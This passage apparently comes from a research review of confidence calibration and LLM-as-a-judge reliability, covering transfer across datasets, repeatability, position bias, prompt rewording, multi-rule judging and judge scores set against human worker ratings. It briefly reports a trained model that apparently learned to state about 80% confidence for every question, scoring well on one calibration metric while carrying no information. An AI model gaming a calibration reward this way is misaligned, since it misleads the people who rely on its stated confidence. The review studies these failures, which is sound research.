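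GSMHard needed the fewest labels. Overconfidence shows up only in wrong answers, and a random sample of 50 contains about 32 wrong answers from Llama on GSMHard, but only about nine from Llama on GSM8K and about three from Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Ma and colleagues suggest including more wrong answers in the sample. That would give the sample the wrong base rate, so the resulting probabilities would need the odds correction or an equivalent reweighting.

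Recalibrating a score with fifty labels can correct its level, but it can't add information the score lacks. On GSMHard, recalibration lowered the ECE of Qwen3-4B's answer-token score from 0.298 to 0.077, but the recalibrated score had a Brier score of 0.217, still slightly worse than the 0.210 of a constant forecast.

### From easy problems to hard ones and back

Ma and colleagues then applied maps learned on one set, unchanged, to the other. The table gives the ECE of the answer-token score. The last column gives the ECE after isotonic regression fitted on labels from the test's own set.

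| Model | Learned on | Tested on | No map | Isotonic | Temperature | Isotonic, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 | 0.019 |

Maps fitted on GSM8K, the easier set, always improved calibration on GSMHard, but maps fitted on GSMHard worsened calibration on GSM8K in three of four cases. The raw scores are overconfident on both sets, but much more so on GSMHard. A map from GSM8K therefore lowers them too little on GSMHard, while a map from GSMHard usually lowers them so far that they become underconfident on GSM8K. Even the transfers that helped left most of the error in place. For Llama, isotonic regression from GSM8K achieved about 37% of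 the error reduction possible with labels from GSMHard.

Moving a map between models was even riskier. A temperature fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same problems from 0.166 to 0.824. Llama's accuracy is also 0.824, which means that its confidence had fallen to nearly 0 on every answer. Qwen's temperature of 3.90 probably spreads Llama's probability over so many other tokens that almost none is left for the answer.

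On GSMHard, the same kind of transfer cut Llama's ECE from 0.622 to 0.304, but it left average confidence at only about 0.05, well below the 35% of answers that were right. Confidence near 0 on every answer produces a smaller error at that accuracy than when 82% of the answers are right.

### Twelve transfers between four question sets

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) tested a single model, Qwen3-8B, on a wider range of questions. The model correctly answered 83% of MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), 75% of the harder MMLU-Pro, 62% of TriviaQA and 21% of PopQA (short factual questions, many about obscure subjects). The starting score was the model's P(True) for its own answer.

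They recalibrated the score in several ways. Plain binning replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin. The other methods use multicalibration, with groups based on the question's topic, the model's written reasoning, or both. To form the reasoning groups, they had another model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each reasoning text, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or treats two answers as plausible.

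One group of MMLU answers shows why the reasoning might help. After recalibration by topic, answers about computer security with a confidence of 70 to 80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% of these answers were right when the reasoning had treated several options as plausible, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

The next table gives the Brier score for each transfer. The last column is the score of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy on the test set.

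| Learned on | Tested on | Raw score | Binning | Topics | Reasoning | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.139 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.139 |
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.186 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
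| PopQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.186 |
| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.236 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.236 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.236 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.166 |
| MMLU-Pro | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.166 |

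Plain binning made the scores worse in five transfers, all involving PopQA, where the model's accuracy is far lower than elsewhere. The only PopQA transfer that worked came from TriviaQA, the set with the next lowest accuracy. Plain binning did worse than the constant forecast in all twelve transfers. A hundred labels from the new set are enough to estimate the accuracy to within about ten percentage points, and that estimate is often more useful than thousands of labels from a different set.

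The reasoning groups transferred much better, improving on the raw score in eleven transfers and beating the constant forecast in eight. Using topics and reasoning together also improved on the raw score in eleven transfers, but was usually slightly worse than using reasoning alone. A plausible explanation is that expressed doubt signals a likely error in most subjects, while topics from an old set may not describe the new questions. The evidence comes from one answering model, and the method needs access to the model's reasoning and a second model to read it.

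### New languages and subjects, without labels

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) recalibrated confidence scores without using known correct answers. They had the model answer each calibration question twice and recorded whether the two answers agreed. They then used isotonic regression to map a confidence score to the observed rate of agreement. The score can be the average token probability or a new score learned by predicting agreement from the model's internal state.

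They tested nine reasoning models from the Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families, using 400 calibration questions per dataset. The mathematics questions came from GSM8K and PolyMath, a set of problems in several languages. The factual questions came from SciQ (science), TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The language tests transferred the method from one group of PolyMath languages to another, for example from Romance to non-Romance languages. The table gives the average ECE.

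| Score | Maths, same set | Maths, new set | Facts, same set | Facts, new set | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| Agreement among 100 new answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

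Recalibrated token probabilities did well on familiar mathematics questions, but on a new set they were worse than the raw ones. The learned score worsened less on the new set, but it was only very slightly better there than raw token probabilities. Both methods still helped on factual questions and new languages. These results are averages over several shifts and models, so either method could still have done badly for a particular shift and model.

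Counting agreement among 100 new answers to each question avoids the transfer problem because it uses nothing learned from older questions. But it takes a lot of computation, and agreement is a poorer guide to correctness on factual questions than in mathematics, as the higher ECE on factual questions shows.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state a confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The reward for the first number depended on how close it was to the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the question, and the reward for the second on whether that particular answer was right. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model from Cohere on 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested the second number on other subjects.

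The table gives the ECE for the smaller model. "Best single" is the best result on each test from four models trained to state one confidence. The last column gives the results for a version with the two training targets swapped.

| Test | Accuracy | Reward for correctness only | Best single | Two confidences | Targets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
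| GPQA (advanced science) | 38.2% | 0.609 | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.317 | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.128 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.789 | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.529 |

Calibration training on mathematics clearly helped in other subjects, and the two-confidence model was the best of those trained on the intended targets. But its ECE roughly tripled on GPQA and TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, it got 5% of the questions right, but its average confidence was about 35%. Such overconfidence is avoidable, since the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were calibrated on SimpleQA when they answered directly.

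The swapped version was slightly better calibrated on mathematics and much worse on SimpleQA, so good calibration on the training distribution was a poor guide to which model would be better calibrated on other questions. The larger model gave similar results overall. With two confidences, its ECE was 0.022 on mathematics, 0.025 on GPQA, 0.111 on TriviaQA and 0.399 on SimpleQA. One of the single-confidence models did better on SimpleQA, at 0.374.

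Another of the larger models had learned to state its confidence only before reasoning. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, almost the best of all, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance. Its ECE was 0.190 on GPQA, 0.183 on TriviaQA and 0.756 on SimpleQA. On each of these three tests, its ECE and accuracy add up to about 0.80, and its accuracy on mathematics was 83%. The model had apparently learned to state a confidence of about 80% for every question.

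### Rewording the question or the answer

Small changes in wording can also change a score. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten sources of confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. They used 1,000 test questions each from Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA, and measured three properties:

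- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence when the prompt's wording changes but the answer's meaning stays the same.
- Stability is the same calculation for differently worded answers with the same meaning, all given to one prompt.
- Sensitivity is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

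Most of the methods were robust and stable, but they were poor at giving different confidence to answers with different meanings (sensitivity). Standard tests can miss this problem. Xia and colleagues simulated confidence that depends only on how easy the question is, like the judge in the earlier example. It had an ECE of about 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but its sensitivity was zero.

Confidence can score high on this measure of robustness and still vary enough between wordings to change a decision. Suppose four wordings of a prompt give the same answer confidences of 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the robustness is 0.95. A company that releases answers at 0.9 or above would release this answer under two of the wordings and withhold it under the other two. The measure also leaves out cases where the new wording changes the answer.

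Low sensitivity is not always a fault. A good judge should give a confidence near zero to both "Rome" and "Madrid" as answers to the question about the capital of France, but giving these different answers similar scores would count as low sensitivity under the measure.

### Marking and its limits

Even when the correct answers are known, the way responses are marked can affect the result. Ma and colleagues measured 65% accuracy on GSM8K for a DeepSeek model, but Zollo and colleagues measured 87% for the same model on a sample of the same problems. Ma and colleagues think their score was low mainly because they required the final answer after a particular marker, while the model had learned to put it in a box. An answer that the marking program can't find counts as wrong, so some of the model's apparent overconfidence may be a formatting problem. Finlay and colleagues used a language model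 to mark answers to TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which adds that model's errors to the measurement.

Judges are often used on questions that have no definite answer to check against. Competent people can disagree about whether a summary is good or a piece of advice is helpful, and a test on arithmetic or trivia can't show whether a confidence of 0.8 is meaningful on such questions. The transfer results above give reason to doubt that it is, since calibration on one set of questions often didn't carry over to another, even when both sets had definite answers.

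These tests also give little evidence about whether people would make better decisions with the scores. Zollo and colleagues came closest to testing this when they withheld the 5% to 90% of answers with the lowest confidence. Their learned score raised the accuracy of the remaining answers more than token probabilities or stated confidence did. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general. But neither test includes a penalty for withholding good answers.

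## Experiments that change how the judge is asked

Researchers can also test a judge by keeping the answers the same and changing one feature of the judging, such as the wording of the instructions or the order of the answers. This often needs no reference labels, because if a judge picks answer A under one wording and answer B under another, at least one verdict is wrong. But the test doesn't show which one, and a judge that passes may be making the same mistake every time.

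### Asking the same question again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. Both answers were good, so many of the choices were close. The flip rate, the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%, but the instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge exceeded 20% on eight tasks.

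The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. If a judge picks A in 80% of runs and B in 20%, the flip rate is 20%, but the chance that two runs differ is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the flips include any effect of order as well as chance.

Much of the chance variation comes from the software picking each token at random according to its probability. Setting the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the software always pick the most probable token, cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the provider runs the model, although the order of the answers may also have contributed.

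*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gives cleaner evidence that a temperature of 0 isn't enough to make a judge's verdicts consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each of 50 prompts ten times, with exactly the same input each time. All ten verdicts agreed on 80% of the prompts. On the rest, any given pair of runs disagreed about a third of the time. The judge still picked the same overall winner between the two models in every run.

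The usual remedy is to run the judge several times and take a majority vote. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three runs, and 95% took 11. On the 15 tasks with flip rates of 10% or more, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs weren't enough for 95%.

The difference follows from simple probability. If a judge picks A in 80% of runs, a majority of eleven runs favours A 99% of the time. If it picks A in 55% of runs, the majority favours A only 63% of the time. When the choice is this close, the majority of 50 runs is itself uncertain, and reporting a tie may be more useful than adding more runs.

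Averaging also reduces the variation in numerical scores. When the same judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, the typical variation between runs gave a single score a 95% margin of error of 1.2 points, which would fall to 0.4 for an average of nine runs. But if a judge's scores are two points too high on average, averaging more runs won't correct the error.

### Rewording the instructions

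Yagubyan also tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of the tasks, running each prompt 20 times per task with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The majority verdict changed on two tasks for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini, or 5 of 20 cases. Wording alone would probably change fewer than 25% of verdicts, because the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, and two sets of 20 runs can produce different majorities by chance on close tasks.

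A judge can give consistent verdicts when a request is repeated but change them when it is reworded. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested the decision model Jev on 48 examples. Jev changed no verdicts in 96 repeated requests, but it changed four of 48 when they paraphrased the judging criteria. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) likewise concludes that a judge can become more stable in one of these ways while becoming less stable in the other.

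Lowering the temperature can have this effect. Suppose a judge picks A in 60% of runs under one prompt and 40% under another. At a temperature of 0, it might pick A every time under the first prompt and B every time under the second. Its answers would then be the same on every run of a given prompt, but the difference between the prompts in how often it picks A would have grown from 20 percentage points to 100.

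Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, study wording with a method from exam design. Item response theory assumes that each text has a hidden quality θ, and that each version of the prompt turns quality into ratings in its own way. The probability of a rating of at least k is

1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k))).

Here β_k is the quality at which a text has an even chance of getting a rating of k or higher, and α is how sharply the ratings respond to quality. Suppose α is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. A text with a quality of 0.5 then gets at least a 4 half the time. If a new wording moves the threshold to 1, the same text gets at least a 4 27% of the time.

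Choi and colleagues made small changes to each prompt, adding typos, line breaks or synonyms, and computed two measures. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of hidden quality among texts with the same rating varies between versions of the prompt. They accept variation of up to 10%. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that comes from real differences between texts rather than estimation error. They require at least 0.7.

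The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-235B, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. None met both standards on every criterion. When rating the relevance of summaries, for example, the spread varied by 5% for GPT-4o and 36% for Llama 4 Maverick. More detailed instructions usually helped, but not always. On the naturalness of dialogue, detailed instructions combined with written reasoning reduced the variation from 28% to 1% for GPT-4o but raised it from 11% to 47% for GPT-4o-mini.

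This measure of prompt consistency can miss a shift in the overall level of the ratings. If a new wording raises every rating by one point, texts that shared a rating before still share one, so the spread within each rating stays the same. The judge appears perfectly consistent, even though far more answers may now pass a fixed threshold.

### Changing the layout of an answer

The Judge Reliability Harness, a free tool from the research organisation RAND, tests whether a judge's verdict changes when it should and only then. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that change an answer's spacing, wording or length while keeping its meaning. Another test repeats the answer unchanged, and another rewrites it so that it deserves the opposite verdict. For graded scales, the tool also writes new answers meant to deserve each grade.

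They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges on student essays graded from 1 to 6 and on two sets of safety questions, HarmBench and FORTRESS, with yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

| Change to the answer | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
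| Layout (three versions) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout do more harm than changes in wording. The comparison with unchanged answers supports this only for HarmBench. On the essays, the judges did no better on unchanged answers than on most of the reformatted ones, so layout alone can't explain their errors there. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did the most harm. Each test used only about ten original answers, so even large differences may be due to chance.

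In a separate test, the tool altered records of AI agents at work to include a rule violation. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 14 of the 16 altered records correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 correctly.

### Swapping the two answers

Suppose a judge slightly prefers answer A but also favours whichever answer comes first. If d is its preference for A and b is its preference for the first position, both in log-odds, then the log-odds of picking A are d + b when A comes first and d − b when A comes second. With d = 0.5 and b = 1, the judge picks A 82% of the time when A comes first and 38% when it comes second.

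Repeating the comparison in one order doesn't remove the position bias. With enough runs, the majority will almost certainly favor whichever of A and B comes first. Judging both orders and averaging the log-odds of picking A removes the bias b and leaves d, which corresponds to a 62% chance of picking A. The bias cancels exactly only if it is equally strong in both orders.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured repeatability and position bias separately. They tested 21 judges at a temperature of 0, with any built-in reasoning switched off:

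- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-oss 120B
- **Anthropic:** Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro
- **Others:** Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B, Mixtral 8x22B, MiniMax M2.7, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5

The next table shows three of them. Self-agreement is 1 if a judge always repeats its verdicts. For position bias, the judge sees every pair in both orders, and the bias is how far the share of verdicts for one position is from 50%. Both are measured on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human preferences. Accuracy is measured on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively right and the other is subtly wrong.

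| Judge | Self-agreement | Position bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 96.4% |

High repeatability is no evidence of accuracy, because a judge that always picks the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when asked the same question again, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time and did only moderately better than guessing on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less consistent but was right far more often.

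The order of the answers also matters more when the choice is hard. For Llama 3.3 70B, swapping them changed 7.7% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, and changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Swapping the order of the answers can't remove a bias toward some feature of an answer, such as elaborate writing. Li and colleagues tested this with pairs that keep the same content but vary the style, and pooled the verdicts from both orders. Jev was right 85.4% of the time when the two answers had the same style and 76.6% when the worse answer was more elaborate. For GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

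### Adding other judges

Some errors are specific to one judge, so adding different judges can help. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 tasks (76%). Cohen's kappa corrects this agreement rate for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so it is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.51, only moderate agreement.

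But judges also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between judges from the Gemini family. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For six judges and r = 0.42, that is about 1.9. Adding five open-weight judges to the group of six raised the reported number of equivalent independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83, because judges shared fewer errors across the two groups than within each group.

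### The mean or the most likely score

A judge's rating also depends on how the user calculates it from the probabilities the judge gives to each score. The mean score, weighted by probability, can separate two answers that have the same most likely score, as an earlier example showed. It can also reverse the ranking given by the most likely scores. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 5 with probability 0.4, a 2 with probability 0.3 and a 1 with probability 0.3. It gives answer B a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 3 with probability 0.1. A ranks higher by most likely score (5 against 4), but B ranks higher by mean (3.9 against 2.9).

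*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares these two readings for GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging. The mean was better at identifying the preferred answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. When models scored answers separately without writing out their reasoning, the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs labelled by quality, from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama.

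Most of this gain comes from breaking ties. On a scale from 1 to 9, the most likely scores were tied for 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's. On those pairs, using the mean gave the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. On the other pairs, the mean and the most likely score were about equally accurate.

Averaging probabilities before choosing a winner also helps when a judge compares a pair in both orders. In the earlier example, the judge picks A with probability 0.82 in one order and 0.38 in the other. Choosing a winner in each order gives one win for A and one for B. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.60, so A wins. For Llama without reasoning, using probabilities in this way raised accuracy on RewardBench from 58.9% to 68.6%.

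Written reasoning narrows the judge's distribution over scores, so taking the mean adds less information. When GPT-4o scored single answers on RewardBench, reasoning reduced the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length. Judges that gave scores and used the mean did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. But small models that only named the better answer often did worse without reasoning. For example, the accuracy of Prometheus on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

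### Judging many rules at once

A judge often checks an answer against a list of rules. The user can show it the whole list or ask about one rule at a time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 500 conversations, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. The judges were Olmo-3-32B-Think, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

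In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The reply describes it as generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57 rules.

Liao and colleagues count a judge as inconsistent when its verdict on a whole list of rules differs from the one implied by its separate verdicts on the rules. A conversation fails the whole list if it violates any one rule. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Within a single reply, the judges combined their verdicts correctly, so the inconsistency came from how they judged each rule. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the long list significantly changed how often the judge found a violation,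 almost always by making the judge more lenient.

Some of the growth with list length would occur even if the judge assessed each rule the same way in both settings. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate checks, independently for each rule. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 2% with two rules and 1 − 0.99⁵⁷ = 44% with 57. The separate verdicts may therefore be too strict, and the experiment had no reference labels to show which method was right.

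This can be hard to settle. In another conversation, the reply tells a slightly drunk user to take over from a much drunker driver. Liao and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B judged the reply to encourage illegal behaviour when the model was given only the relevant rule, and safe behaviour when it was given the full list of rules.

Requiring the judge to give a verdict on each rule before its overall verdict reduced inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5. Training was more effective. When Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma for giving a verdict on the full list that matched its separate verdicts, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. They note that training the separate verdicts to match the full list would be equally valid.

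They also had Gemma rewrite the rules to make them less ambiguous. The two best versions stated which rules take priority and added exceptions. These versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of the conversations consistent, while making 4.0% newly inconsistent. Because the long list makes judges more lenient, a pass rate measured with all the rules at once isn't comparable with one measured rule by rule.

### Asking the judge how sure it is

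*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 judges for a verdict and a confidence score on JudgeBench. The judges were GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Nemo, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Most were overconfident. The ECE was 0.118 for Qwen3-235B, 0.393 for GPT-4o and 0.742 for Mistral-Nemo.

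Other sources of confidence were no better for GPT-4o. Its ECE was 0.451 when confidence came from token probabilities and 0.471 when it came from the share of ten runs that agreed. The runs often agreed on a wrong verdict.

The size of these errors is uncertain. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was only 20%, while guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so the scoring probably counted something besides picking the worse answer as wrong, such as a tie or an unreadable verdict. GPT-4o's accuracy was 49.7%, compared with 66.7% in the tests by Norman and colleagues on the same benchmark. Its average confidence was about 89%, so the higher accuracy would reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy from 39 points to 22.

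Li and colleagues report newer measurements for 15 judges: Jev, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four Qwen models. GPT-6 Astra was right on 93.1% of JudgeBench pairs. When it stated a confidence of at least 0.9, it was wrong 2.0% of the time on JudgeBench and 3.5% of the time on RewardBench.

A large share of errors still came with high confidence. On JudgeBench, 25% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 12% of Jev's. A person who reviewed only low-confidence verdicts would miss all of these errors. Newer models are also not always better at stating confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on their own answers to 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

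Results also differed sharply between kinds of question. GPT-5.4 was right on 90.9% of JudgeBench pairs. When Li and colleagues asked it to detect made-up claims in 200 general answers without reference text, it agreed with the human labels only 56.0% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.96. GPT-4.1 mini and Jev did about as badly. Some of the labels may be wrong, since a recheck of a related set found faulty labels on 24 of the 26 items where both Jev and GPT-6 Astra had been marked wrong.

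## Judge scores compared with human ratings and better choices

When a task, such as drafting a letter, has no definite answer, the reference label has to be a person's rating. A tester can then check whether the judge prefers the same answers as people do and accepts as many answers as they do.

Lyu and Thompson made this comparison with ratings from an existing survey of US workers. Each worker named an occupation they had experience in and rated AI-written responses to a task from that occupation. The survey has 45,796 ratings. The test set contains 4,501 of them, from 901 workers, and shares no workers or tasks with the training set.

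The workers rated how a manager would view each response, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means starting again from scratch, and a 4, 5 or 6 means the response is useful after major, moderate or minor edits. A 7 is minimally sufficient without edits, and a 9 is superior without edits. Responses that meet the threshold of 7 are therefore usable as they are. The workers gave an average rating of 6.97 and rated 61.1% of the responses 7 or higher.

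The study covers 33 judge configurations, each a combination of model, prompt and settings. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5). The Qwen configurations include versions trained further on 36,649 of the workers' ratings. Some configurations scored one response at a time, and others scored all the responses to a task (usually about five) together.

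### Ordering barely better than counting words

To measure how well judges order responses, Lyu and Thompson took pairs of responses to the same task in which workers had rated one higher than the other. A judge scores 1 for putting a pair in the workers' order, 0 for reversing it and 0.5 for a tie, so guessing gives an average of 0.5. All 33 configurations did better than guessing. The median average score was 0.631, and the best was 0.658, from a Qwen model trained on the workers' ratings.

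A much simpler program reached a pair accuracy of 0.643. It counts how often each word appears in a response, gives more weight to words that few responses contain, and predicts the rating with a linear formula fitted to the same 36,649 ratings. The program isn't given the task, so it can't check whether a response completes it. A judge's pair accuracy of about 0.64 is therefore weak evidence that the judge understands the work.

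The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because most were not trained on the workers' ratings. The word counts may also reveal which AI system wrote a response, since the same 47 systems and variants wrote the responses in both the training and test sets. But for a user who already has thousands of ratings, word counts order responses about as well as a good judge does.

### Pass rates from 3% to 98%

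The judges differed far more in how high they scored the items than in how they ranked them. The table shows five configurations, the word-count program, and the workers. Average error is the judge's average score minus the workers' average score.

| Scorer | Pair accuracy | Average error | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one at a time | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Qwen trained on ratings, one at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
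| Qwen trained on ratings, listwise with examples | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one at a time | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Word counts | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |
| Workers | | 0 | 61.1% |

The first two rows have almost the same pair accuracy, but their average scores are 4.4 points apart. A reader would conclude from one that almost nothing is usable and from the other that almost everything is. This is a real example of the earlier algebraic result that the order of scores doesn't determine how high they are.

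Of the 33 judge configurations, 29 gave lower scores than the workers on average, and the median pass rate was 43.9%. Llama was more lenient than the workers and gave almost every response an 8. It scored the two responses differently in only 5% of the pairs, which is why its pair accuracy is so close to 0.5.

### The right average and the wrong pass rate

GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest average error of any judge, 0.12 points, but its pass rate was 17.3 percentage points too high. This can happen because a pass rate depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls on, while an average uses the exact value of every score.

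Suppose workers rate five answers 4, 5, 7, 9 and 9, and a judge rates them 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. Both averages are 6.8. The workers accept three of the five and the judge accepts four, because the judge's scores cluster just above the threshold while the workers' are spread out on both sides of it.

GPT-OSS had the same problem in a milder form. Its scores were only 83% as spread out as the workers', and many were close to 7. Because the workers' average was almost exactly at the threshold, a small shift can make the pass rate very wrong for a judge whose scores cluster near that average. In the extreme case of a constant score equal to the average rating in the training data, the average error on the test set was only −0.05, but the pass rate was 0% because the constant was slightly below 7.

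### Correcting the average and correcting the verdict

Lyu and Thompson then used worker ratings to correct the judges' scores and tested each correction on tasks not used to fit it. The table gives the error in the pass rate, in percentage points, across 32 configurations. It omits one configuration that, because of a technical fault, scored only 22% of the responses.

| Correction | Median error | Largest error |
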